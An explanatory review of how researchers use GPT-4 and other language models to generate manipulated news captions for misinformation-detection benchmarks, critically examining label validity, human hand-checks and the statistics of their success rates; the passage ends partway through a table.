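# Using GPT-4 to write manipulated training and test data: methods, validity and human checking

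## Why researchers manufacture false captions

A misinformation detector is a program that judges whether a piece of content, such as a news photograph with its caption, is misleading. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, define misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent, so the term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies. Researchers need many false captions to build or test a detector, and real ones are hard to collect, so they make their own. Since 2023, many have used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to write them. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write text on request. Researchers usually ask GPT-4 to reverse the tone or meaning of a true caption.

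### Training data and test data

In *XFacta*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) define a post as a pair P = (I, T), where I is one or more images and T is the claim in the text. The detector has to decide whether P is real or fake.

A detector learns from examples that each carry a label, the answer recorded as correct. During training, the program guesses the answer, and a training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make later guesses more accurate. The detector is then evaluated on examples that weren't used in training, and in the simplest case its score is the share it gets right. Researchers usually split one collection into a training set and a test set. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026), for example, splits the 11,000 image-text pairs in MMFakeBench into 8,800 for training and 2,200 for testing. The same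 study also trains on one collection and tests on another, which is harder because the detector can't benefit from quirks specific to the first collection. Other collections are only for testing, such as *MFC-Bench* (2024), which has 35,000 samples for evaluating ready-made models that read both images and text.

When the data are artificial, it matters whether a wrong label is in the training set or the test set. A wrong training label teaches the detector something untrue, but thousands of sound examples may outweigh it. If the label is in the test set, a correct answer can be marked wrong, and nobody can see that from the final score.

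### Why real examples are scarce

Datasets on misinformation spread through images or videos "remain scarce", according to *MultiCaption* (2026), and most take their examples from professional fact-checkers (*MMMMM*, 2026). Fact-checking is a small profession and has recently been shrinking. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026. Ten projects had started during 2025 and more than 30 had stopped. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of responding organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Fewer organisations covered each listed topic than the year before.

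Even a finished fact-check may not provide a usable example. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, gathered about 398,000 published reviews to build a collection of 25,000 claims. The collection is smaller partly because they stopped processing once they had enough claims. But reviews also often lack the post that prompted the verdict. When the team searched for the original posts, it recovered nothing for 105,000 reviews, more than half of those it checked at that stage, and had to discard them.

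Rothermel and colleagues also had too few true claims. Fact-checkers focus on claims that look harmful, and only about 0.3% of the reviews covered a true one. A detector needs both true and false examples, so they had language models write about 32,000 corrected versions of the false claims they had collected.

Hand-checking keeps such collections small. Xiao and colleagues read every fake post in their set and ended up with 1,200. They list 662 false items in VERITE, a test set of real cases, and 410 in the older MediaEval set. NewsCLIPpings, which an algorithm assembled, has 816,922.

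A middle way is to take real posts and accept rougher labels. Fakeddit, as described in *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025), labels over a million Reddit posts by the forum they came from. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) drew more than 150,000 posts from Community Notes, the system in which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. Keyword rules and a model sorted the posts by type, and on a hand-checked sample of the image posts the sorting agreed with people 91% to 95% of the time. Real material is therefore available in bulk, but it has gaps. The collection holds only posts that somebody had flagged as misleading, and the paper cites earlier work in which only about 11.5% of proposed notes gathered enough agreement to be published.

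In their count, 60.2% of the misleading image posts were miscaptioned, meaning they paired a real picture with text that misstates what it shows. AI-generated pictures made up 16.3%. This is also why researchers who manufacture misleading examples put so much of their effort into captions.

### Four ways to falsify a pair

In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman cutting a ribbon in front of a smiling crowd, and the caption reads "Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay to cheers from residents." This is the source caption, the original that researchers presume to be true. They create a manipulated sample by deliberately altering the caption, the image or both.

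The crudest method creates an out-of-context pair by giving a photograph an unaltered caption from another picture. For example, the photograph of the ribbon might get the real caption "Mayor Ilse Brandt opens a new ward at Harrow Bay hospital." Early collections matched images and captions at random, and the results were often absurd and easy to spot. NewsCLIPpings improved on this by searching for captions that resemble the image or its original text, so that the mismatch looks plausible.

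Entity replacement changes a name, a place or a date, as in the caption "Mayor Tomas Keel reopens the library in Harrow Bay to cheers from residents." It is easy to automate, but it easily produces implausible captions because the software matches little more than the type of entity, such as replacing one country with another. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, show swapped captions that put the Indian parliament in Bangladesh and the street of Skeldergate in San Francisco, so a detector can reject them without using the image.

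Sentiment reversal turns a positive text negative, or the other way round. Here, changing one word is enough: "Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay to jeers from residents." The mayor, the library and the town still match the photograph, and the only evidence against the caption is people's expressions.

In a full rewrite, the generator, the model that writes the manipulated text, can change any part of the text. It might write, "Residents blockade Harrow Bay library after Mayor Ilse Brandt sells the building to developers." Papadopoulos and colleagues used a model that reads both images and text to rewrite news captions this way, and it turned a march against austerity into a march in favour of it. With this much freedom, though, the model sometimes falsifies nothing. Given a caption about a new shopping centre in Kigali, the same model kept the subject and only made the caption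 longer, adding a mention of parked cars.

These categories overlap. The last three all produce miscaptioned images, as Papadopoulos and colleagues define them, and replacing "cheers" with "jeers" changes a fact about the crowd as well as the sentence's tone.

### How DGM4 reversed a caption in 2023

Before GPT-4, reversing a caption's sentiment took several specialised models run in sequence. The best-documented case is DGM4, a dataset of 230,000 news samples that Shao, Wu and Liu (2023) introduced in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*. Its photographs and captions come from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Of the samples, 77,426 are untouched and 18,588 have a caption with reversed sentiment; the rest have swapped captions or altered faces, and many combine two changes. Shao and colleagues chose sentiment because changing a caption's tone disturbs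 its match with the picture less than swapping the caption does, and they expected the change to be more harmful and harder to catch.

*Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the longer account of how captions were manipulated. The existing tools for changing the sentiment of a text were trained on product, restaurant and film reviews, and Shao and colleagues judged them unsuitable for news. So they built their own news corpus. They used a sentiment classifier trained on Twitter posts to sort the captions into positive, negative and neutral, then dropped the neutral ones, which left 21,194 positive texts and 19,602 negative.

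For the next step, deletion, and the one after it, DGM4 used two models from Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019), *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*. The first, the Delete Transformer, begins as a sentiment classifier. The classifier computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, and each weight governs how much a word contributes to the result. Sudhakar and colleagues tested each set by cutting the words it weighted most heavily from a batch of sentences and checking how well the classifier still recognised the original sentiment. They kept the set whose cuts reduced recognition the most. A good deletion would reduce the mayor's caption to "Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay to … from residents."

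A second model, the Blind Generative Style Transformer, then fills the hole. It builds on the first GPT, a much smaller ancestor of GPT-4. Nobody has thousands of captions in matching happy and unhappy versions to train it on, so Sudhakar and colleagues trained it to restore sentences instead. The model receives the leftover content c of a sentence x, together with the sentence's own sentiment s, and learns to reconstruct the original by maximising the sum of log p(x | c, s) over the corpus. To reverse a caption, researchers feed in the same leftovers with the opposite sentiment, so that a caption about cheers ideally becomes one about jeers.

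Finally, Shao and colleagues ran sentiment analysis on each new sentence to check that the tone had flipped, and filtered out bad output such as sentences with repeated phrases. They marked the added sentiment words as fake so that a detector could also learn to locate them.

Human annotators checked the deletion step on 200 review sentences. They found that the model had removed all the sentiment words in 89% of them and had wrongly removed other words in 12%. News is probably harder. The sentiment in a review is mostly in opinion words, so changing "delicious" to "bland" still describes the same meal. In a news caption it is often in the verb, and changing the verb can change the event, as in a DGM4 example that replaces "greeted" with "detained".

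The final sentiment check correctly accepts "detained" because the tone did flip, but it measures only tone. It would also accept "Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay after years of delay", which is gloomier than the source caption and could be true. No step in the text pipeline tests whether the new caption is false. The check is also less independent than it looks. In Sudhakar and colleagues' design, the generator drafts five candidates and the Delete Transformer, acting as a sentiment classifier, picks the one that scores highest for the target sentiment. A second sentiment classifier then checks that sentence, so an error common to both would go undetected.

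### Why a plain instruction replaced the pipeline

Each of these methods performs only one kind of edit. A researcher who wanted to exaggerate a death toll, or to make a protest look like a celebration, would need a new corpus and new training. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) avoided this by describing the change they wanted in ordinary English and having a large general-purpose model make it, with no training for the task and no examples of the target style. Models at the time needed more than an instruction to do this reliably. Theirs failed to return a valid answer 25.4% of the time when given only the instruction, but 0.6% of the time when the prompt first showed a handful of unrelated rewrites.

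Three years later, a simple instruction was usually enough. In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) gave GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, only an instruction. In English it reached the requested sentiment in 93.4% of cases, against 84.5% for the better of two systems trained for the task, and it kept the content about equally well (81.4 against 81.5 on a similarity score out of 100). The scoring classifier was right only 93.4% of the time, so the exact margin is not very reliable, but human raters who read 50 outputs also preferred GPT-3.5 on sentiment. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the prompted models were promising but did not surpass the earlier systems. In Hindi, GPT-3.5 with only an instruction did slightly worse than the best earlier system (83.4% against 85.4%).

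Convenience explains more of the switch than accuracy does. One sentence of instructions replaces a corpus, two trained networks and a set of filters, and a different sentence produces a different manipulation. However, Reif and colleagues warned that their method gave less control over the output than trained systems do, and that the model often made things up. Its rewrites averaged 107 characters, compared with 82 for people doing the same job and 66 for the source texts. In a false caption, extra material can add a second, unintended falsehood or make the fakes recognisable by their length.

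Anyone who uses such captions, from GPT-4 or any other generator, has to check whether the model changed the text as instructed, which it has not done if it turns the cheers in Harrow Bay into "warm applause". They also have to check whether the new caption is false or misleading. The caption about years of delay follows the instruction but may still be accurate, and if it is labelled "manipulated", a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. Finally, they need to know whether a good score on these captions carries over to real cases. A detector might flag every invented jeer in the test set and still miss the miscaptioned photographs that people share on X, which can only be found out by testing it on real cases, such as those in VERITE.

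## How dataset papers describe the rewriting

### Two requests to GPT-4

GPT-4 rewrote the captions of 1,000 of the 35,000 samples in *MFC-Bench*. The paper calls this edit "text style transfer" and applies it to pairs from VisualNews, a large set of captioned news photographs. For each caption, GPT-4 received one request to judge whether the text was positive or negative and a second to rewrite it with the opposite sentiment. The photograph stayed the same. The rest of this part of the benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs with unaltered captions, so random guessing gets about half the answers right.

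The idea was that a change of tone can give readers a different impression of the same person and event, for example by making something sad seem funny. In the team's example, a man named Marty Hahne needs a licence and a disaster plan for his rabbit. The rewritten caption is more critical and dramatic, and makes the requirements look burdensome and excessive.

The team describes the original rabbit caption as neutral, though, and the procedure as described made GPT-4 choose between positive and negative. Many news captions only record who is doing what and where. For these, the choice is close to arbitrary, yet it determines the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4 labelled the rabbit caption positive, the opposite was a complaint about red tape. If it had focused on the word "disaster" and labelled the caption negative, it would have had to write something cheerful about how well the rabbit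 was protected. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in DGM4 by removing neutral captions before making any changes.

The rabbit caption also casts doubt on the "Manipulated" label the benchmark gives such pairs. If Hahne needed a licence and a plan in the original, he presumably still needs them in the new version. GPT-4 has added the opinion that the rules are excessive, which no photograph can confirm or refute. To put its three tasks on one scale, the benchmark also counts everything labelled "Manipulated" as "Non-Fact". That is reasonable for a photograph with a swapped face, but it puts a slanted caption in the same class as a false one.

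The benchmark's other textual edit, entity replacement, did not use GPT-4. The team used a name-recognition model, a small program that marks the people, places and dates in a sentence, to find captions that mention a person. Software then replaced the place or time with one drawn at random from a list of thousands. In the printed example, Justin Trudeau is greeting people in Saint John, New Brunswick, and the altered caption places him at the Tower of London. A random place is almost never the right one, so the new caption is almost certainly false and its label correct, even when the swap is absurd. GPT-4's reversals read more naturally, but the procedure does not ensure that they are false.

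### Changing the words and leaving the picture alone

In *Fake News Detection and Manipulation Reasoning via Large Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT reverse the meaning of a headline by substituting words. In a headline about the Chinese hurdler Liu Xiang returning triumphantly to "heated extolling", ChatGPT changed the quoted phrase to "harsh questioning". This is safer than the rabbit caption because it changes what happened, and a reader could check a news report to see whether people praised Liu or interrogated him. But ChatGPT left in the word "triumphantly", which clashes with "harsh questioning", so a reader might suspect the headline without knowing anything about Liu.

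The HFFN dataset has only 655 samples, and the team put a lot of human work into it. Before ChatGPT changed anything, volunteers removed source items without clear faces or a strong connection to known facts, and a program removed those whose picture and text matched poorly. Afterwards, ten hired annotators wrote explanations of what was wrong with the fake items, but the team had told them which kind of manipulation each item contained. Annotators who already know that a headline is fake will look for a fault and are unlikely to notice if there isn't one.

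Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, started with text and added pictures later. They used gpt-3.5-turbo to produce rumours in three ways: inventing them on a given subject, rewording existing rumours that sounded artificial, and altering facts in true claims from two fact-checking collections. They then found a news photograph that seemed to support each rumour or used an image generator to make one. For politics and some of the gossip, they used only existing photographs to avoid creating new high-risk images. The reworded rumours' labels are least likely to be wrong, since those claims were false before the model reworded them.

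MMFakeBench also contains sentiment reversals, which Liu and colleagues took from DGM4. They put these in a category for pairs whose text and image are each accurate but don't belong together, and removed some DGM4 captions because the edit had made them factually false. Reversing a caption's sentiment can therefore make it false, but in the team's judgement it doesn't always do so. MFC-Bench makes no such distinction among its 1,000 rewritten captions.

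### Writing text to agree with an altered picture

In *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that real forgers usually keep picture and caption consistent, and that collections such as DGM4 are too easy because they don't. In response, they built SAMM, a dataset of 260,970 samples, of which about 69,000 have an altered emotion in both the photograph and the caption. They alter the photograph first.

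Suppose they start with the photograph of Mayor Brandt in Harrow Bay. They show her face to Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that reads images, and ask whether she is happy or sad. If the answer is "happy", an editing program turns her smile into a frown. Qwen2-VL also works out which name in the caption belongs to that face. Then Qwen2.5, a related text-only model, receives the caption, the name and a randomly chosen word for sadness, and adds the word to the caption. It might write, "A downcast Mayor Ilse Brandt reopens the library in Harrow Bay to cheers from residents."

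The printed instruction tells Qwen2.5 to add only emotion and not to change the meaning. The caption doesn't have to be false for the pair to count as manipulated, because somebody has edited the mayor's face. The question about her expression also allows the answer "don't know", so the model doesn't have to find an emotion in a blank face. Shen and colleagues inspected 500 samples from each task they gave the two models. In every task, over 95% met "the required standards", which they don't define.

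*The Coherence Trap* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the source caption. Its dataset, MDSM, has 441,423 samples. For the fabricated texts, Qwen2-VL is given a photograph and a list of the people in it, and writes a new text to match. Some of the photographs have a swapped face or a changed expression, so the "manipulated" label is again correct even if the text happens to be true. The others are unaltered, and the label is correct only if the text is false.

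This design could label true text as fabricated. Given the unedited ribbon-cutting photograph and the name Ilse Brandt, Qwen2-VL might write "Mayor Ilse Brandt cuts a ribbon in front of a cheering crowd". MDSM would record that sentence as fabricated even though it is true. Zhang and colleagues wanted made-up texts that fit the picture, but without the source caption, the model's input doesn't show which facts the text has to contradict. Their account of the construction describes no step that compares the new text with the original.

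### Fixed phrases and explicit falsehoods

*DGM4+* (Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model only for the unmanipulated text. The team used an OpenAI image generator to make 5,000 news-style pictures of people in impossible places. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote neutral one-sentence captions, with no names or locations that a detector could use as a shortcut. To add emotion, the software attached a clause such as "appears anxious". For captions meant to be irrelevant, it drew a person, an action and a place from prepared lists. One resulting caption describes a school principal who appears anxious while standing on the rings of Saturn.

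A fixed clause is crude, but the builders know exactly which words they added, and the model can't make a second change. It also avoids the choice between positive and negative. However, it can't provide a false report of a real event, because the principal and the school don't exist.

*VMD-FACT* introduces RAVM, a collection of short videos with accompanying claims, and contains the most explicit demand for falsehood. A language model receives a claim and a longer description and has to choose one kind of change, such as a wrong place, a false cause or an emotional slant. Under the instruction printed in the paper, the new claim must be untrue or misleading, not merely a rewording of the original. One fake claim places Oktoberfest in Berlin, and another blames the colours of autumn leaves on chemicals that state governments spray to attract tourists.

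Under the same instruction, the model must also decide whether the manipulation is harmful or unharmful, which the paper calls intent polarity. This differs from sentiment. The claim about the leaves isn't gloomy, but it might make people distrust their government, whereas putting Oktoberfest in Berlin would mostly inconvenience tourists. It is unclear how the builders recorded this label, since the instruction permits only two lines of output, the new claim and the new description. Other models then score the finished video for quality, fit with the claim and whether the pair looks like fake news. None of the printed scoring instructions includes a comparison of the new claim with the original.

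| Collection | What writes the text | What it receives | Instruction | Filter or check described | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MFC-Bench*, sentiment part | GPT-4 | News caption | Judge as positive or negative, then express the opposite | Small hand-check | Manipulated, counted as Non-Fact |
| HFFN, from Jin and colleagues | ChatGPT | Headline | Substitute words to reverse the meaning | Screening of source items | Fake, with a written explanation |
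| MMFakeBench rumours, from Liu and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | Subject, rumour or true claim | Invent, reword or alter facts | Matching of rumours to supporting images | False text |
| SAMM emotion edits, from Shen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Caption, name and emotion word | Add the emotion, keep the meaning | 500 samples per task | Manipulated, with altered words marked |
| MDSM, from Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | Photograph and names | Write a matching but invented text | None for the text | Fake, with type of manipulation |
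| DGM4+, from Singh and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, fixed clauses and lists | Constrained prompt with examples | Describe the scene neutrally | Faces, lettering, duplicates, caption length | Type of manipulation |
| RAVM, from *VMD-FACT* | A language model | Claim and description | Make one kind of change that misleads | Models score the video | Real or fake, harmful or unharmful |

### What the scores measure

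In 2024, *MFC-Bench* reported results for 18 models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, did best overall with an F1 score of 69.4, compared with 80.3 for people. These scores are averages of the F1 scores for the two labels. For each label, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and R is the share of samples with that label that the model identifies.

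GPT-4o's overall score hardly depends on the captions that GPT-4 rewrote. The score is the unweighted average of the model's results on three tasks: 60.4 for manipulation, 84.8 for out-of-context pairs and 63.0 for checking claims against a picture. The rewritten captions and their unaltered counterparts make up only 2,000 of the 31,000 samples in the manipulation task, so a model could fail on all of them and still get a respectable overall score.

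On those 2,000, most models did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro shared the highest accuracy, 56.8%. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, had an accuracy of 47.3% and an F1 of 34.2, apparently because it missed nearly all the rewritten captions. A model that always answers "not manipulated" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% on the unaltered captions, which gives an F1 of 66.7 for that label. Its F1 for the other label would be 0, so its average would be 33.3, very close to GPT-4V's score. The team also found separately that GPT-4V tended to answer "no".

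That may be a failure to notice manipulation or a fair response to captions like the one about the rabbit, which perhaps contain nothing false, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores. The results were much the same when the team tried a prompt that told the models to look for text rewritten with the opposite sentiment.

Three professional fact-checking annotators voted on 100 of these samples and got 78% right. They were noticing something, although a person can distrust a melodramatic caption without finding an error in it. They got only 59% right on the random places and times, where the labels are more reliable but a photograph of, say, a politician shaking hands seldom shows which town he is in.

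In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger successor to the model that wrote MDSM's texts, without any training examples. It scored 57.4% on MMFakeBench, 56.2% on MDSM and 51.6% on DGM4. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, scored higher on all three after training on at most 750 examples from each, with 66.7%, 63.0% and 60.8%. A few hundred examples can't have taught it much about world affairs, so it more likely learned what the builders of each collection count as manipulated, or what their edits tend to look like. These results don't cover the strongest models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

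*VMD-FACT* recently tested language models on RAVM's claims alone. Qwen3-8B did best, judging 64.7% correctly, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged only 57.3% correctly. *VMD-FACT* takes this as a sign that the claims are highly deceptive, but some may be impossible to judge from memory. For example, one fake claim is that a vocal problem cut short Mariah Carey's performance at the 2025 MTV awards, and a model whose training data doesn't cover that evening can only guess.

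### Whether anyone could make the same data again

Anyone can download the finished *MFC-Bench* captions and test a new detector on them, but the paper leaves out details needed to make more by the same method. *MFC-Bench* gives exact versions for the OpenAI models it tested, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", but for the rewriting it names only GPT-4. OpenAI has released several models under that name and decides how long each stays available, so a researcher wouldn't know which one to use and might not be able to get it. The paper also describes the two requests to GPT-4 without giving their wording, and small differences in wording could change the captions considerably. For example, "Express the opposite sentiment" would produce quite different captions from "make this caption misleading".

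For SAMM, by contrast, Shen and colleagues publish their instructions and use Qwen models that can be downloaded, so a researcher who has saved a copy can keep using it. Another team could repeat the rewriting step and count how often it goes wrong, although the results would differ in detail because the procedure picks faces and emotion words at random.

Zhang and colleagues also used a downloadable model, but they withhold their prompts and generation pipeline so that forgers can't use them. Vetted researchers who sign an agreement can get the data, with watermarks on the images. This is a reasonable precaution for a collection of realistic fakes. But without the prompts, outsiders can't see how firmly Zhang and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to produce something untrue, and the labels on the unedited photographs depend on that.

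### How far a builder's own account can be trusted

A dataset paper is good evidence of what its builders meant to do and how many samples they ended up with, but weaker evidence of what the software did. *MFC-Bench*, for instance, describes entity replacement in three ways. In one passage, the software replaces a place or time with a random one. In another, it replaces the text around a person's name with a different context. A prompt for the tested models describes swapping such contexts between two captions. These methods would produce rather different fakes. The manipulation scores are also inconsistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro has an F1 of 61.6 in the main results, the best of any model, but 36.6 in an appendix.

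Such slips are common, and a reader can catch them only where a paper describes the same thing twice. The success rate that a dataset's builders report is harder for a reader to question. It depends on whether the checkers looked only for a change of tone or also for a false statement, and the small hand-check of the rewritten captions has to be read with that in mind.

Mistakes can also carry over from one dataset to another. Shen and colleagues built the training data for *CORE* from 100,000 SAMM pairs. They gave one of three large models the details of each manipulation and had it explain why the news was false, then had the other two judge whether the explanation was plausible. They did not ask the first model whether the news was false. If a label was wrong, the model could still write a convincing reason for it, and a detector trained on the data would learn from both the wrong label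 and the explanation.

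## What people find when they check the samples

### Three students and four kinds of edit

The hand-check in *MFC-Bench* covered the four kinds of edit that the team made itself: GPT-4's rewritten captions, replaced places and times, changed backgrounds, and photographs redrawn by an image generator. The team picked 100 samples of each at random. Three senior undergraduate or graduate students in computer science independently compared each altered sample with its original and judged whether the manipulation had succeeded. The success rate was 98% for rewritten captions, 99% for replaced places and times, 97% for changed backgrounds and 100% for redrawn photographs.

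The students didn't check the swapped faces, altered expressions and photoshopped pictures, which came from DGM4 and Fakeddit. The team relied on those datasets being "time-tested and frequently cited". It also counted the good reputation of GPT-4 and the image generator as a safeguard. Reputation is weak evidence that the samples are good, because a model that is excellent in general can still write many bad captions if the prompt is badly worded.

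The team doesn't explain how it combined three verdicts into one success rate, or whether it removed the samples that failed. Removing them would have made little difference, because the students never saw the other 900 rewritten captions, and about 18 of those would also be bad at the same failure rate.

### Whether the caption changed and whether it is false

For the rewritten captions, "success" meant that GPT-4 had expressed the opposite sentiment, as the team asked. A student could pass the caption about Marty Hahne's rabbit without considering whether it was true, because it had plainly become more hostile. The 98% is therefore evidence about the captions' tone, not about how many deserve the label "Non-Fact".

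Tone can change a great deal while the facts stay the same. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite misleading captions from sober news prose into sensational, biased or emotional language, with an instruction not to add or remove any facts. In one example, a firefighter struggling alone against a wildfire because of budget cuts becomes a lone hero abandoned by a negligent government. Ideally, the same instruction would make a true caption sensational but keep it true.

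The model doesn't always change only the tone. In one example, an explosion that "raises questions" about government transparency becomes one that "sparks outrage", and whether anybody was outraged is a factual matter. A change of tone can therefore add a new claim that may be false, and a reviewer checking only the tone has no reason to look for it.

Checking for falsehood also takes more material. A student who compares the caption about the Harrow Bay library reopening "after years of delay" with its source can see that the delay is new, but needs a news report to find out whether there was one. It is easier to check whether the new caption contradicts the old one, because that takes only the two captions. Replacing "cheers" with "jeers" creates a contradiction, but adding "years of delay" does not. If the students had also checked this, the team would have had a rough count of the captions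 whose labels could be trusted.

The three professional fact-checkers who provided the benchmark's human baseline voted without seeing the originals, so their votes are not a second check of the labels. On the manipulation task, their votes matched the label 75.7% of the time, averaged over all seven kinds of edit, five of which alter the picture.

The students passed 99% of the samples with replaced places and times, while the fact-checkers got only 59% of such samples right. The results differ because the students had the original caption and could see that "Saint John" had become "the Tower of London".

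Fact-checkers disagreed with the label on 22 of the 100 samples in the rewriting category. In each case, either they missed a manipulation or the label is wrong. Rereading those 22 would have been a quick way to look for bad labels, but the team reports only the totals.

### What 98 out of 100 leaves open

The students saw a tenth of the rewritten captions, so their success rate is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of samples. For 98 out of 100, the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. For 100 out of 100, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the whole dataset is certain to be perfect.

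*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed in simulations that such intervals break down for small samples, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no data. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.98 and n = 100, this gives 0.962 ± 0.032, or about 93.0% to 99.4%. The table applies it to all four of the students' results. It counts the three verdicts on a caption as one sample, because a bad caption is likely to fail with all three students.

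| Edit | Passed | 95% Wilson interval | Altered samples in the benchmark | Failures within this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rewrite | 98 of 100 | 93.0% to 99.4% | 1,000 | 6 to 70 |
| Replaced place or time | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 838 | 1 to 46 |
| Changed background | 97 of 100 | 91.5% to 99.0% | 2,000 | 21 to 169 |
| Redrawn photograph | 100 of 100 | 96.3% to 100% | 5,000 | 0 to 185 |

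The ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the four methods means little. The ranges are also slightly too wide for the smaller sets, because the formula assumes that the samples come from an unlimited supply.

At the upper end of the range, 70 of the rewritten captions are failures. If all 70 are still true, a perfect detector would call them unmanipulated and be marked wrong each time. Its recall on the manipulated captions would be 93% instead of 100%. Its recall on the 1,000 unaltered captions would stay at 100%, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, would fall by 3.5 points to 96.5%. The best models in 2024 got 56.8% on these samples, so failed rewrites explain very little of their low scores.

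Captions that follow the instruction but remain true could lower a detector's score far more. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 1,000 were like the rabbit caption, a detector that judged truth perfectly would have a recall of 70% and a balanced accuracy of 85%. Nobody has counted how many such captions there are. A confidence interval around the 98% would not account for this problem, since it covers only chance variation in which captions the students saw.

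When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of drawing 100 good samples in a row is (1 − q)^100, which drops to 5% when q is about 3%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n samples contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For the redrawn photographs, that means up to 150 failures among 5,000. The Wilson figure of 185 is higher because that interval splits its 5% chance of error between two ends, while the rule of three puts it all at one.

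By the same rule, reviewers who want to be confident that fewer than 1% of samples fail need to check 300 and find no failures. With only 1,000 rewritten captions, it might be simpler to read them all. At half a minute each, one person could finish in a little over eight hours, and the team could then remove the bad captions instead of estimating how many there are.

### Why agreement scores are hard to read

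The success rate reviewers report is less informative if they disagree about which samples are bad, so researchers usually report agreement as well. A common measure for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the share of samples on which they agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

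When almost every sample passes, kappa can change greatly depending on one or two items. Suppose two students check 100 captions and each rejects two, but not the same two. They agree on 96 captions, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.96. Two people who each pass 98% of captions at random would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608 of them. Kappa is therefore −0.02, slightly worse than chance. If the students reject one caption in common, kappa is 0.49, and if they reject the same two, it is 1.

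*High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as a paradox that arises when nearly all cases fall into one category. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, it affects all kappa-type measures, so adding a third reviewer doesn't remove it. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares alternatives and finds that AC1 stays very close to the raw agreement in such cases. AC1 would be 0.96 for the two students, but it would be even higher if both had passed everything without reading it, so it can't show whether the students would recognise a bad caption.

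*MFC-Bench* also reports an intra-class score of 0.705, which compares the variation between samples with the variation between reviewers, and an average Spearman correlation of 0.714, which shows how similarly two students ranked the samples. These measures also depend on a handful of rejections, so they can be modest even when the success rate is 98%. The success rates imply that about six of the 400 samples failed. If the answers were yes or no, two students who each rejected six samples would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.71 if they shared four or five of those rejections. One more shared rejection would raise it by about 0.17.

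It is better to mix in samples that should fail, such as harmless paraphrases, without telling the reviewers which they are, than to switch to a different statistic.

### Asking whether a caption could mislead

DeceptionDecoded, the collection that Wu and colleagues built, was checked in this way by three graduate students.

The dataset's 12,000 image-caption pairs come from 2,000 news items in VisualNews, which also supplied the news photographs for MFC-Bench. GPT-4o took the role of a news creator with an aim, such as stirring up political division, and a plan for achieving it. For each item, it wrote a subtly misleading caption, a strongly misleading one and a faithful paraphrase, and an image generator produced a version of the picture to match each caption.

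One photograph shows people laying flowers near the crash site of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. In the paraphrased caption, residents are still laying flowers. In the subtle misleading version, the locals are "seemingly indifferent" to the site, and in the strong version they are celebrating. Both misleading versions make the tone darker, as a sentiment reversal would, but they also change what the people are doing.

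The students compared 120 altered captions and 120 altered pictures, in shuffled order, with the originals. They judged whether each new version distorted the original's meaning or implication in a way that could mislead readers. This test is much closer to what a misinformation label should mean than a check of whether the edit succeeded. In further rounds, they judged whether the samples were realistic and whether they fitted the creator's intent. The table gives the share that passed by majority vote, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, in brackets.

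| What the students judged | Captions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading or not, compared with the label | 99.2% of 120 (0.877) | 89.2% of 120 (0.703) |
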